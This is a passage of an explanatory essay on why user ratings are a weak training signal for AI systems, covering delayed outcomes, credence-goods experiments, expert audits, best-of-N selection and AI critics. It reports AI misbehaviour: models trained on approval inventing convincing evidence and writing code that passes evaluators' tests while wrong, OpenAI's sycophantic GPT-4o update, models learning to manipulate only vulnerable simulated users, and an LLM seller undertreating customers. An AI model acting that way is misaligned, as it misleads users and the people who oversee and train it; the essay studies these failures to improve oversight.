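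Randomized trials avoid the problem of who chooses to return. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,302 British adults had 20-minute conversations. Of those who discussed personal problems with GPT-4o, 75% said they had followed its advice when asked two weeks later (timing from Popular Science, *Stop asking AI for life advice*), but this didn't improve their well-being. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports a month-long trial comparing chatbots that tried to build a relationship with the user and chatbots that avoided doing so. The relationship-seeking chatbots improved people's mood during a conversation by 2.5 percentage points more, but this benefit shrank over time and didn't lead to better psychological or social health. Ratings collected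 right after each conversation would probably have favored the relationship-seeking chatbots.

### Why late feedback is hard to use

Most users never report how an answer turned out. Sharma and colleagues could see only single conversations, so they would have missed anyone who expressed regret in a new chat or to a friend. Researchers can follow people for longer if they recruit them in advance, but that takes a lot of organization, and a developer can't do it for every question its users ask. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) recruited 1,400 American adults for a three-week trial in which those assigned to a chatbot completed 12 conversations and answered regular surveys.

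The users who report back may not be typical. Suppose 10,000 people follow some advice and it fails for 20% of them. If 5% of the disappointed users write back but only 1% of the satisfied ones do, the developer receives 100 complaints and 80 thanks, so the advice seems to fail more than half the time. This bias matters less when comparing two versions of the advice. The worse version will still get a higher proportion of complaints, provided that disappointed users write back at the same rate for both versions, and satisfied users do too.

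Outcomes also depend on things other than the AI's answer. Suppose good interview advice raises an applicant's chance of getting a job from 20% to 25%. Most applicants who follow it still won't get the job, and one in five who follow bad advice will. If applicants waited for the decision and rated the advice by the result, good advice would get good ratings only 5 percentage points more often than bad advice, so m = 0.05 in the earlier formula. With a presentation effect of s = 0.1, about two-thirds of the ratings would have to come from people who had waited before plain good advice could be rated above polished bad advice. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a developer would need results from about 1,100 applicants for each version of the advice.

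The developer may have replaced the model by the time a slow outcome is known. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update after three days, so anyone who followed its advice for a month before rating it would have rated a model that was already gone. Old ratings are still somewhat useful, because a reward model trained on them can score a new model's answers as long as those answers resemble the old ones. But a developer that waits six months for each round of feedback can make only two rounds of corrections a year, compared with 365 in principle if it waits a day.

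### Delays short enough to wait out

If you ask for a script that renames 500 photos, you can test it on a copy of the folder within a minute. If it fails, you will probably paste the error message into the same conversation, and the developer can learn more from that than from a thumbs-down. You also find out the same day whether a recipe or a driving route worked, but by then you have closed the chatbot, so a developer would have to ask you the next day how it went. You would still remember, and the same model would probably still be running, though a bad result might be partly due to your oven or the traffic.

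Some errors go undetected even when the user sees a good result the same day. A route that gets you to the airport on time may be ten minutes longer than one you never tried, just as the buyer of the $950 dishwasher never learned about the $770 one. Ratings given after the outcome is known are therefore good at detecting answers that fail, and much worse at detecting answers that work but aren't the best available.

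Advice about a job application or a houseplant takes weeks to show its result. Waiting is still possible, but luck and the user's own actions matter more, so a developer would need many similar cases to learn much. It can't reasonably wait for the results of a retirement plan or a diet meant to prevent heart disease. Some answers have no fixed delay at all. A badly drafted clause in a lease might cause trouble next month, in five years or never, depending on whether the landlord and tenant fall out. (Other answers stay unverified even after the user has acted on them, because the user lacks the knowledge to judge the result.)

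### Training on delayed outcomes

Some recent research trains models on delayed results by replaying or predicting them. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) uses simulated businesses, in which a decision may pay off only days later. The researchers restore a business to its exact state on a chosen morning and run four continuations, each with the same history and the same future random events as a recorded reference run. Since luck is the same in every run, a continuation that earns more than the reference must do so because of the model's decisions. This comparison isn't possible with real users, who can't repeat a year with different advice.

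Even then, the signal can be too sparse to learn from. If the reward records only success or failure and all four continuations fail, training can't favor one over another. With a basic prompt, the model beat the reference 8.3% of the time, so all four would fail about 71% of the time if their outcomes were independent. A prompt with better formulas and advice raised the success rate to 37.5%, which would cut the chance of four failures to about 15%.

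*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) replaces most of the waiting with predictions. The system trains one model to propose AI experiments, and a second model predicts how much each proposal would help, so researchers don't have to run them all. Records of real experiments make the predictions more reliable. But the second model reads the proposal, whereas the simulated outcome in the shopping experiment was supposed to be independent of the chatbot's pitch. A proposal could therefore earn a high reward by sounding promising, which is the same weakness that immediate user ratings have. The researchers also add predicted results to the records that the proposing model trains on, so prediction errors could persist.

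Neither system learns from what happened to ordinary users weeks after a conversation. Sharma and colleagues recommend research on training that accounts for users' long-term outcomes, and suggest that AI assistants could occasionally check in with users. A check-in the next day would be enough for a recipe, but one about the garden bench would have to wait until spring.

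## Checks that need knowledge the user lacks

If a chatbot tells you that the crack in your ceiling is only old plaster, you can look at the crack every day for a year and still not know whether the chatbot was right, because you don't know how a dangerous crack differs from a harmless one. A surveyor could probably tell you in ten minutes. By contrast, anyone can see in spring whether the stain on a garden bench has peeled.

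### What a check requires

The knowledge you need for a check depends on which quality you are checking. A diner who can't cook can still judge how a soup tastes, because tasting takes far less training than cooking, but can't tell whether the kitchen cooled the stock quickly enough to keep it safe.

Suppose you want to remove the wall between your kitchen and living room, and an engineer sends you a drawing of the steel beam that will hold up the floor above. You can check the room measurements. A second engineer would also ask what the ends of the beam will rest on, because the load that the whole wall carried will now press on two small areas. If the drawing leaves this out, you won't notice, because you don't know it belongs there. If someone told you to ask about it, you could at least put the question to the first engineer and see whether the reply made sense. So the knowledge you lack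 may be small, but you need someone who has it to tell you what it is.

People often ask AI systems about things they don't know, so they are often poorly equipped to check the answers they rate. This does little harm if they only lack a fact. Someone who doesn't know when a bridge opened still knows that the town archive is a better source than a stranger's guess. It does more harm if the question calls for judgment, because a lack of knowledge then lowers r, the chance that a check exposes an error. Hiring an expert such as a surveyor raises r again, but the check then costs a few hundred euros.

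### Search, experience and credence goods

Economists sort goods by when the buyer can judge their quality, a classification that goes back to Phillip Nelson in 1970. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before buying them, but can judge experience goods, such as wine, only after trying them (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, *The Economics of Credence Goods*, 2011). In 1973 Michael Darby and Edi Karni added credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatments, whose quality the buyer may be unable to judge even after buying them.

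You can judge some AI answers by reading them, such as a limerick about your cat. You can judge others by trying them, such as instructions for making your printer use both sides of the paper. But you may be unable to judge some answers even after trying them. If you use a cream the AI recommended for a rash and the rash clears up within a week, you still don't know whether you needed the cream, because many rashes clear up on their own.

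The kind of good also depends on the user. For a dermatologist looking at the same rash, the recommendation is close to a search good. A developer that pools ratings from both users sees two thumbs-up, but only the dermatologist's is good evidence that the advice was right.

Economists use "credence good" in two slightly different senses. In one, which Dulleck and colleagues adopt, buyers see how things turned out but don't know what they needed, as with the rash. In the other, buyers don't even know what they received. People who buy tuna, for example, can't taste whether the fishing crew used methods that spare dolphins. A letter in Japanese is a credence good in this second sense if you can't read Japanese.

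Sellers can take advantage of knowing more than their customers. Dulleck and colleagues mention a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors may be healthier, but the gap could also exist because some patients had operations they didn't need.

### Laboratory markets for credence goods

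Dulleck and colleagues tested what protects such customers in laboratory markets with 936 students, half of them sellers and half customers. In each of 16 rounds, a customer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and didn't know which. The seller found out and could provide a cheap treatment, which cost the seller 2 points and fixed only small problems, or an expensive one, which cost 6 and fixed both. If the treatment worked, the customer earned 10 points minus the price. Sellers posted both prices in advance, and if the customer stayed out, each side got 1.6 points.

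A seller could cheat by giving the cheap treatment for a big problem (undertreatment), giving the expensive treatment for a small problem (overtreatment), or giving the cheap treatment and charging for the expensive one (overcharging). Customers learned only their own earnings after each round, so they could recognize undertreatment but could not directly recognize the other two.

The researchers then varied the rules. Liability forced sellers to fix the problem. Verifiability let customers see which treatment they had received, so sellers had to charge the matching price. Reputation let customers recognize sellers they had dealt with before. The table gives the results for markets without competition between sellers.

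| Rule | Customers who bought | Undertreatment (of big problems) | Overcharging | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 53% | 88% | 18% |
| Reputation | 63% | 56% | 62% | 27% |
| Verifiability | 50% | 60% | Impossible | 16% |
| Liability | 82% | Impossible | 75% | 84% |

Liability made by far the biggest difference, although sellers still overcharged most of the time. Overcharging only moves points from the customer to the seller, while undertreatment leaves the customer with an unsolved problem.

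In theory, verifiability should have worked as well as liability. If a seller charges 6 for the cheap treatment and 10 for the expensive one, the profit is 4 either way, so the seller has no reason to provide the wrong one. But sellers offered prices with equal profits only about 4% of the time. They most often charged 6 and 8, which earned them 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one. Customers could see which treatment they had received, but they didn't know which one they needed. A chatbot that lists the pages it opened and the steps it took puts its user in a similar position, because the list is useful mainly to someone who knows what the chatbot should have done.

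Reputation is the rule that most resembles user ratings. It brought in more customers and reduced overcharging, but it didn't reduce undertreatment, and the rise in gains from 18% to 27% wasn't statistically significant. Customers did respond to failures. In the markets without liability or reputation, 57% bought again in the round after a treatment that worked, compared with 32% after one that didn't. But the cheap treatment fixes half of all problems, so even a seller who always provides it looks honest half the time. Dulleck and colleagues contrast their markets with earlier experiments by Huck, Lünser and Tyran on experience goods, in which customers could see quality after buying and reputation did improve results.

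Combining reputation, verifiability and competition between sellers brought the gains to 46%, the best result without liability. The participants were students playing for about €14 each, and the software enforced liability perfectly, which no court can do.

### Language models as sellers and customers

Erlei (2025), in *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, ran a one-round version of these markets online, with four sellers competing for four customers. Some customers dealt with human sellers and others with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, instructed to maximize the seller's earnings. The model always chose the cheap treatment unless liability prevented it. With no rules, 66% of customers were willing to buy from human sellers but only 44–50% from the model, depending on which examples of earlier markets Erlei had shown it. Under liability, the figure was 77–78% for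 both.

Liability protected customers from unsolved problems but not from high prices. When the model had seen no examples, its customers earned about a quarter less than customers of human sellers, while the model's side earned more than twice as much as the human sellers.

The model cheated partly because Erlei had told it to care only about the seller's earnings. It also often cheated without a stated goal in simulations where it played both sides. All of the simulated customers bought something when there was liability, and none did without it.

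Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the model and choose its goal. With no other rules, participants in these markets earned 74% of the maximum income when customers could see the chosen goal and 52% when they couldn't. (These percentages include what people earn by staying out, so they aren't comparable with those in the table.) Customers who could see the goals moved towards models instructed to maximize the total earnings of both sides. People who can't judge a treatment may still be able to judge what the seller is trying to do. But in the experiment the stated goal was always the real instruction. Chatbot users have to trust the company's account of its goal, and training can produce behavior the company didn't intend, as OpenAI found with its flattering update.

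Using AI agents as customers doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.1 played all the sellers and customers for 16 rounds. When there were no rules and sellers were told to maximize their own earnings, prices fell quickly and almost all customers bought from the fourth round on, although the sellers planned to undertreat nearly everyone throughout. Each group of four customers earned $55 in total when they could recognize individual sellers and $160 when they couldn't. They would have earned $102 by staying out of the market.

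When sellers had no stated goal, reputation helped instead, and customers earned $184 with it, compared with $103 without it. Each result comes from only 15 simulated markets with one model, so the reversal may not generalize. But the GPT-5.1 customers chose mainly by price, and a record of past cheating helps little if customers don't act on it.

### Star ratings and tested quality

*Navigating by the stars* (De Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, 2016) compared average user ratings from online shops with test scores from the magazine Consumer Reports for 1,272 products in 120 categories. Of two products, the one with the higher user rating performed better only 57% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss, according to a 2016 press release from CU Boulder, where de Langhe taught. Ratings also did not predict resale prices, often rested on too few reviews, and were higher for more expensive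 products.

Those reviewers had usually bought the product, but owning a product doesn't reveal everything a test does. Cyclists can tell whether a helmet is comfortable, but unless they crash, they won't find out how well it absorbs an impact.

The paper drew several published replies. Winer and Fader (2016), in *Objective vs. Online Ratings*, found the low correlation unsurprising, partly because different people use products differently. They also doubted that it mattered, since shoppers consult several sources and make better decisions when those sources aren't correlated. Simonson asked whether objective performance matters at all. In their response, *Star wars* (2016), de Langhe and colleagues maintained that it does, and that their point was how much people overtrust ratings.

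Winer and Fader are right if stars measure something else that shoppers care about, such as comfort. But the lack of correlation with test scores doesn't show that they do, because random numbers are also uncorrelated with test scores and wouldn't help anyone choose. The dispute matters less for an AI developer that wants true answers, because truth corresponds to the test score.

Ratings can still help customers who know little. Erlei cites a field experiment by Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter on repairs, in which letting customers diagnose the fault themselves didn't improve outcomes but online ratings did. Ratings may make a seller behave better even if each customer notices only some of the cheating.

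### Second opinions and liability

A user who can't judge an answer can ask another source. Suppose two AI systems each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time, with independent errors. They agree 68% of the time, and when they do, they are right 94% of the time. When they disagree, the user knows that one of them is wrong but not which.

Two AI systems are likely to make some of the same errors because they learn from much of the same text. Suppose each is right 80% of the time, both are wrong on the same 10% of questions, and their remaining errors are independent. When they agree, they are right only 86% of the time. Human experts can share errors too. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough to color any map so that neighboring regions differ, and mathematicians generally accepted it until one of them found the flaw eleven years later.

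Liability doesn't require the customer to know anything about the subject, but somebody has to prove that the answer was wrong. Erlei and Meub point out that it is often impossible to prove that an expert committed fraud or was negligent. Proof is easier when a third party checks the work anyway. Suppose a company promises to pay any penalty caused by its tax chatbot's mistakes. The customer doesn't need to know tax law, because the tax office will look for underpayments. But the tax office has less reason to point out a deduction that the chatbot missed, so the company would rarely pay for that kind of mistake. Liability doesn't change the ratings, but it gives the company a separate reason to look for errors that users don't report.

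### Auditing a sample of answers

A developer can also pay experts to check a small share of the answers. Suppose they check 400 answers chosen at random and find that 280, or 70%, are right. The margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points whether the system has given ten thousand answers or a billion, because it depends on how many answers the experts check.

The sample can also show how to interpret ratings of answers that no expert has checked. For a realistic size of effect, take the earlier medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, in which people without medical jobs agreed with 83% of right AI answers and 52% of wrong ones. If users approve of answers at the same rates, the audit will find that they approved of about 232 of the 280 right answers and 62 of the 120 wrong ones. From these rates, the developer can work out that

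approval rate = 0.52 + 0.31 × (share of answers that are right)

If users approve 65% of answers about tenancy law, the calculation gives an accuracy of about 42%. The developer can repeat it for hundreds of topics, using ratings it already has and only 400 expert reviews.

The formula works only if wrong answers about tenancy are as hard to spot as wrong answers in the audited sample. It can also become outdated when the system changes. In the example, the original version is right 70% of the time and has an approval rate of about 74%. If a new version has an approval rate of 80%, the formula gives an accuracy of 90%. But its accuracy could still be 70% if it has become more persuasive and users now approve of 73% of its wrong answers. To detect this, the developer needs to audit every new version.

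Training on the ratings requires a different correction, one that varies with the kind of answer. Subtracting the same amount from every answer's score changes nothing, because under the Bradley–Terry formula only the differences between scores matter. Suppose users approve of 85% of confidently worded answers and 65% of cautious ones, but experts find both kinds right equally often. The 20-point gap then doesn't reflect accuracy, and the developer can use a few hundred expert reviews to remove it from millions of ratings. With 200 reviews of each kind, though, a gap of up to about 9 points in the experts' results could be due to chance. The developer also has to suspect that confident wording matters before it can compare the two kinds.

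Small random samples usually miss rare errors. If one answer in 10,000 recommends a dangerous combination of drugs, a sample of 400 has about a 4% chance of containing such an answer. Checking more of the answers about drugs would help, but the developer has to know in advance to look there.

An audit can't make ratings informative if users approve of right and wrong answers equally often. The 0.31 in the formula then becomes zero, and the approval rate doesn't depend on accuracy. The developer can still estimate accuracy from the experts' own sample, but the other ratings add nothing. If the experts can't tell which answers are right, as with a diet that nobody has tested in a trial, the audit only replaces the users' guesses with better-informed ones.

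## What training on ratings does to weak checks

An expert audit can measure how well ratings track the accuracy of an AI system's current answers. Training on those ratings changes the answers, so a check that caught most errors before training can miss most of the errors that remain afterward.

Suppose an AI system writes short programs, and users try each one on a few ordinary inputs before rating it. Out of every 100 programs, 60 are right, 36 are wrong and fail the test, and 4 are wrong but pass it because they break only on unusual inputs, such as an empty list. The test accepts 4 of the 40 wrong programs, a false positive rate of 10%.

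The developer now trains the system, with a score r of 1 for a program that passes and 0 for one that fails. The idealised formula that Shapira and colleagues use for RLHF multiplies each program's share by e^(βr) and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%. At β = 3, 91% of the programs are now right, 6% are wrong but pass, and 3% are wrong and fail. The system is much better, but the test now accepts 69% of its wrong programs, although users test as carefully as before. A developer who still assumed that the test caught 90% of errors would see 2.7% of programs fail and conclude that 3% were wrong, when in fact 8.8% are.

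Training helps less on harder tasks. Suppose only 5 programs in 100 are right, 4 are wrong but pass, and 91 fail. The right programs and the wrong ones that pass get the same score, so under the formula their ratio stays 5 to 4 however long training continues, and accuracy can't rise above 56%. The formula only redistributes answers the system already gives. Real training can do worse, because the system may find new ways to pass and users may prefer a wrong program that looks tidier.

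### Picking the best of many answers

A developer can also use a check without training the system on it. In best-of-N selection, the system writes N answers and the developer keeps the one that a judge scores highest. The judge might be a reward model that the developer trained on user ratings. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, calculate how much best-of-N selection loses when the judge is flawed.

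Put an answer's true quality G and the judge's score P on scales with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. If the two follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), then

G = ρ × P + √(1 − ρ²) × Z

Here Z is the part of quality that the judge can't see. Z is independent of the scores, so it still averages zero for the answer with the highest score. The expected quality of that answer is therefore ρ times its score. For a perfect judge, ρ = 1 and the expected quality equals the score, so choosing with a flawed judge gains ρ times as much quality as choosing with a perfect one.

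With 4,096 answers, a perfect judge would pick one about 3.6 standard deviations better than average, and a judge with ρ = 0.5 would pick one about 1.8 standard deviations better. When Reddy M and Karmakar simulated this case 20,000 times, the flawed judge achieved 50.2% of the perfect judge's gain. The flawed judge can make up the difference by looking at more answers, but it needs about 31 to match what a perfect judge gets from 4.

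In this model a flawed judge wastes effort but never does harm, because its picks keep improving as N grows. That conclusion depends on the assumptions that each answer is an independent draw, that both quantities follow a bell curve, and that the judge's errors are pure noise. The errors in the program example are all of one kind, so they aren't noise, and a system can learn to produce them.

Reddy M and Karmakar also tested judges whose errors follow a pattern. In a small test, each program was a sequence of four arithmetic steps, such as doubling or adding 1. The judge predicted how well a program would work from its steps, without running it. A program picked at random gave the right output about 8% of the time. Running 2,048 programs and picking the best raised this to 83%. The judge's picks improved until it had about 512 programs to choose from and then got worse, falling to 10% at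 2,048, even though the scores it gave its picks kept rising.

In a larger set of programs, a judge with a measured ρ of about 0.5 achieved only 32% of the perfect judge's result at N = 4,096, and the quality of its picks levelled off instead of getting worse. The researchers had predicted that the formula would carry over to cases like this one, but they report that it didn't.

The results were more encouraging when AI models judged programs written for ordinary Python exercises. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weaker judge, read the programs without running them. Its picks were 83.5% as good as the best available when it chose between two programs, and 72.9% as good when it chose among 32. The stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 85.5% to 82.1%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Giving a better judge more programs to choose from therefore does less harm, at least on these exercises, which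 were fairly easy for Sonnet.

Selection can do damage even when a system isn't trying to deceive the judge. When Reddy M and Karmakar told a model to write subtly wrong code, most of the code turned out to be right, and the weaker judge didn't overrate it. But the most overrated program among 32 honest attempts scored 0.53 too high on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more answers a system produces, the more likely it is that one of them has a flaw the judge misses.

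### Evaluators with three or ten minutes

Wen and colleagues tested in 2024 whether training on an imperfect signal also makes answers harder for people to check. They used Llama-2-7B for reading comprehension questions and Deepseek-Coder-7B for programming tasks. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

For each reading question, the model had to choose between two answers about a passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and would take perhaps 15 minutes to read in full, so the evaluators could only look things up in them. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to check a program and could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments,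 which gave them a reason to make an effort.

The researchers trained the reading model in two ways, one with a reward model built from Chatbot Arena votes and the other with a reward model that imitated people's judgments of arguments about the same kind of question. They had too little data to build a reward model for programs, so they used a stand-in that rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for the problem. In a pilot study, evaluators had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the stand-in roughly copied what they did. Its verdicts correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, while the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

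| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. An error rate of 58.5% on a two-option question is worse than chance, so the trained model's arguments were leading people to the wrong answer. The evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as the original's, spending slightly longer on them (558 seconds compared with 540) and writing slightly more tests.

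The trained reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The original model had sometimes defended one option and then chosen the other. The trained programming model wrote more tangled code, so evaluators gave up on reading it and relied on their tests. Its wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had no access to those tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

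The two-test reward makes this kind of failure likely, and a real reward model might have been harder to exploit. But the reading results came from ordinary reward models and showed the same problem. When Wen and colleagues trained models directly on whether the answers were correct, the models improved at the task and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the damage came from the gap between the training signal and the truth, not from training itself.

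Small models may exaggerate the effect. A model that can't learn to solve the problem can raise approval only by being more convincing, whereas solving the problem may be easier for a stronger model. The study also didn't vary the evaluators' skill or time. But its worst result came from the reward model whose training data most resembled the task, so matching the ratings to the task isn't enough to prevent the effect.

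*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern with other measures. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, an increase of 48%. On a product-advice test, the model also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). Approval and misleading language rose together, which supports part of Wen and colleagues' finding, but the results don't show how often people misjudge the answers they try to check.

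However, the Anthropic reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested seems to have held up under the selection applied, as does Sonnet in the Python exercises. Neither test involved full training, which applies much stronger selection.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, better use of what the system remembered about each user, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believed that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check." Sycophancy is the tendency to flatter users or agree with them regardless of the truth. OpenAI added that user feedback sometimes favors agreeable responses, and that this probably made the sycophancy worse.

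OpenAI published this early assessment a week after the release, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs data. Memory may also have contributed. OpenAI defended the signal too, saying that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That seems right, but a user who receives a pleasant falsehood has no reason to press thumbs-down, so complaints are more informative than the lack of them.

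Approval from users who tried the new model also persuaded OpenAI to release it. A live test based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can't reveal a flaw that comes from training on those ratings, because users like the flawed answers for the same reason in both. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company hadn't asked its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

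OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published in the days after the withdrawal, blamed the problem on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. The later account said OpenAI was adding sycophancy tests to its release process, and would block releases over problems such as hallucination and deception even when it couldn't measure them precisely and the user tests looked good. OpenAI also planned to give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The most useful of these changes bring in judgments that the system didn't train on. Long-term satisfaction is harder to use because delayed outcomes are hard to train on.

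Nie and colleagues, on Meta's team for social characters, used thumbs-up ratings more cautiously. They used predicted ratings to choose which past responses to train on, but not as a direct reward for the model, and they called the direct use of such signals an open research question. They also removed comparisons in which one response was much longer or had many more emojis, so that the reward model wouldn't learn to prefer those features. To detect whether a chatbot was exploiting its reward model, they evaluated it with a second model that compares two responses side by side. The second model helps only with errors that the two models don't share, and both started from the same Llama model and learned from the same annotators' preferences.

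### Training on individual users

An AI system that can tell which users are easy to win over can treat them differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

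Training on ratings can reward a system for manipulating only vulnerable users. As a hypothetical example, suppose a manipulative answer raises the thumbs-up rate by 40 percentage points among the vulnerable 2% of users and lowers it by 10 points among the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the overall rate by 9 points, but manipulating only the vulnerable users would raise it by 0.8 points. A random audit of 400 conversations would include only about eight with vulnerable users.

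This result depends on whether the system can recognize those users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) cites theoretical work by Siththaranjan and colleagues on the opposite case, in which the system can't tell which type a user is and training settles on the average preference of all types. With the numbers above, training would then discourage manipulation. Real chatbots fall between the two cases, because a single message may reveal little about a person but a long conversation or a memory of earlier ones can reveal a lot.

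The users in that experiment were simulated, so it shows what a model can learn through training but not how many real people are vulnerable. Later research suggests the training signal doesn't have to be a rating. According to *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Ibrahim and colleagues found in 2026 that training a model to be warm made it more likely to agree with users' factual mistakes in emotional conversations.

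### AI critics

AI systems can also help with the checking. Leike, like Christiano, suggested that a second model could point out flaws, which the evaluator would only have to confirm.

To measure whether a critic helps, researchers need tasks that are too hard for people to judge alone, but then the researchers don't know the right verdicts either. Leike described another researcher's solution, which is to take a real answer, plant a flaw that is hard to notice, and show each evaluator either the original or the flawed version. Only some evaluators get help from the critic. Because the researchers know what they changed, they can count how often each group finds the flaw.

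In an experiment by Leike's team, evaluators who saw criticisms written by a language model found more flaws in summaries written by AI systems, by people, and by people who had inserted a subtle flaw. Leike described the effect as still fairly small. An audience member objected that evaluators might learn to spot signs of tampering instead of errors, and Leike agreed that this was hard to rule out. Planted flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

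Explanations can make checking worse if they only support the answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites an experiment by Si and colleagues in which people checked facts using a language model's explanations. They worked faster but accepted wrong claims when the explanations were convincing. A critic avoids part of this problem by arguing against the answer.

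Even a good critic misses some flaws. If a developer trains on ratings from users who have a critic, the training favors answers in which the critic finds nothing wrong, including answers with errors it can't detect. Fewer errors get through than if the users checked alone, but those that remain are the ones that neither the critic nor the users catch.

### Answers that are easy to follow

A developer can also train the system to write answers that are easier to check. Zhang and colleagues describe work by Kirchner and colleagues (2024) in which a model learned to write solutions that could convince a weaker model checking them. People with limited time also found these solutions easier to check.

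Wen and colleagues' programming model, by contrast, learned to write code that was harder to read. An important difference is that their reward was fixed, so the model could keep exploiting the same weakness. In Kirchner's method, as Reddy M and Karmakar describe it, the two models train against each other, so the checker has a chance to learn each new trick.

Reddy M and Karmakar warn that a format designed for checking may exclude good reasoning that is hard to write down. An answer that is easy to follow doesn't make ratings more accurate unless raters work through it.

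### Questioning an answer step by step

A user can check an answer by asking the AI system about one part at a time and stopping when there is enough evidence. Zhang and colleagues worked out when this is reliable for a person who has limited time and sometimes makes mistakes.

The user's evidence starts at 1. Each time the answer passes a check, the user divides the evidence by the highest probability that the check would pass a false claim. Freivalds' test passes a wrong matrix product at most half the time, so each pass doubles the evidence, and five passes bring it to 32. If the answer fails any check, the user rejects the claim. A user willing to accept a false claim at most 5% of the time accepts once the evidence reaches 20.

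This works because evidence for a false claim doesn't grow on average, whatever the AI system replies. If it reached 20 more than one time in twenty, its average would be above its starting value of 1. But each extra check gives the user another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

Assuming certain rates of human error, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of checking a matrix product with the same total effort. A person who multiplies the matrices directly gets it right 93.8% of the time, and so might accept a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time. Five rounds of Freivalds' test, each done correctly about 99% of the time, lower that limit to 3.3%, and a correct product still passes at least 91% of the time. If direct multiplication were half as mentally demanding as assumed, it would also meet the 5% limit on accepting wrong products, without splitting up the work.

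The method becomes impractical when each check covers too little. Suppose an AI system proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts, which amounts to 100 separate requirements. The organizer checks one requirement at random each time and judges it correctly 90% of the time. If one requirement fails, each check has a 0.9% chance of catching it. The organizer would need 332 checks that find no conflict to reach the threshold. Twenty checks would catch the conflict only about 17% of the time.

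The user also has to know how likely each check is to expose a false claim. They can know this if they check requirements drawn at random from a complete list, but not if they ask an open question such as "Why do you think this lease is valid?" Zhang and colleagues let users ask open questions for guidance but don't count the replies as evidence. Most questions that people ask chatbots have no complete list of requirements, so users would have only the replies to open questions.

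### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Zhang and colleagues used AI models rather than human participants. In their simulations, one model defended an answer and a second, usually weaker, model questioned it freely. The simulations had no threshold or error guarantee, so they mainly show how well one AI model can check another.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers against Claude Haiku 4.5. Answers that Haiku accepted and Sonnet had never changed were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for all other answers. The gap was similar for GPT-5.4 and its smaller version, at 97.6% compared with 62.8%. With two Gemini models, the answers were mostly right in both groups, so the gap was 6.6 points and could be due to chance.

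The results were much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions. Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged but only 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was true. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, did better, but Gemini still accepted 37% of the wrong first answers, along with 74% of the right ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check hard claims and challenged only those it partly understood. If so, a user asked to rate a structural engineer's drawing would have the same problem.

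Haiku was better at rejecting deliberate falsehoods than honest mistakes. It accepted only 6% of the wrong answers that Sonnet was told to defend on GPQA, or 9% when Sonnet also knew it was facing a smaller model. It accepted 15% of the wrong answers that Sonnet gave in good faith, although there were only 47 of these. Honest mistakes are concentrated on the questions that a model finds hard, and a similar model is likely to find them hard too. The deliberate falsehoods covered all 198 questions, including many easy ones.

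AI judges also have biases. Zhang and colleagues cite research showing that these judges favor answers because of their position or length, or because the judges wrote them. A system trained on such a judge's ratings can exploit these biases as easily as it can exploit a person's taste for confident wording.

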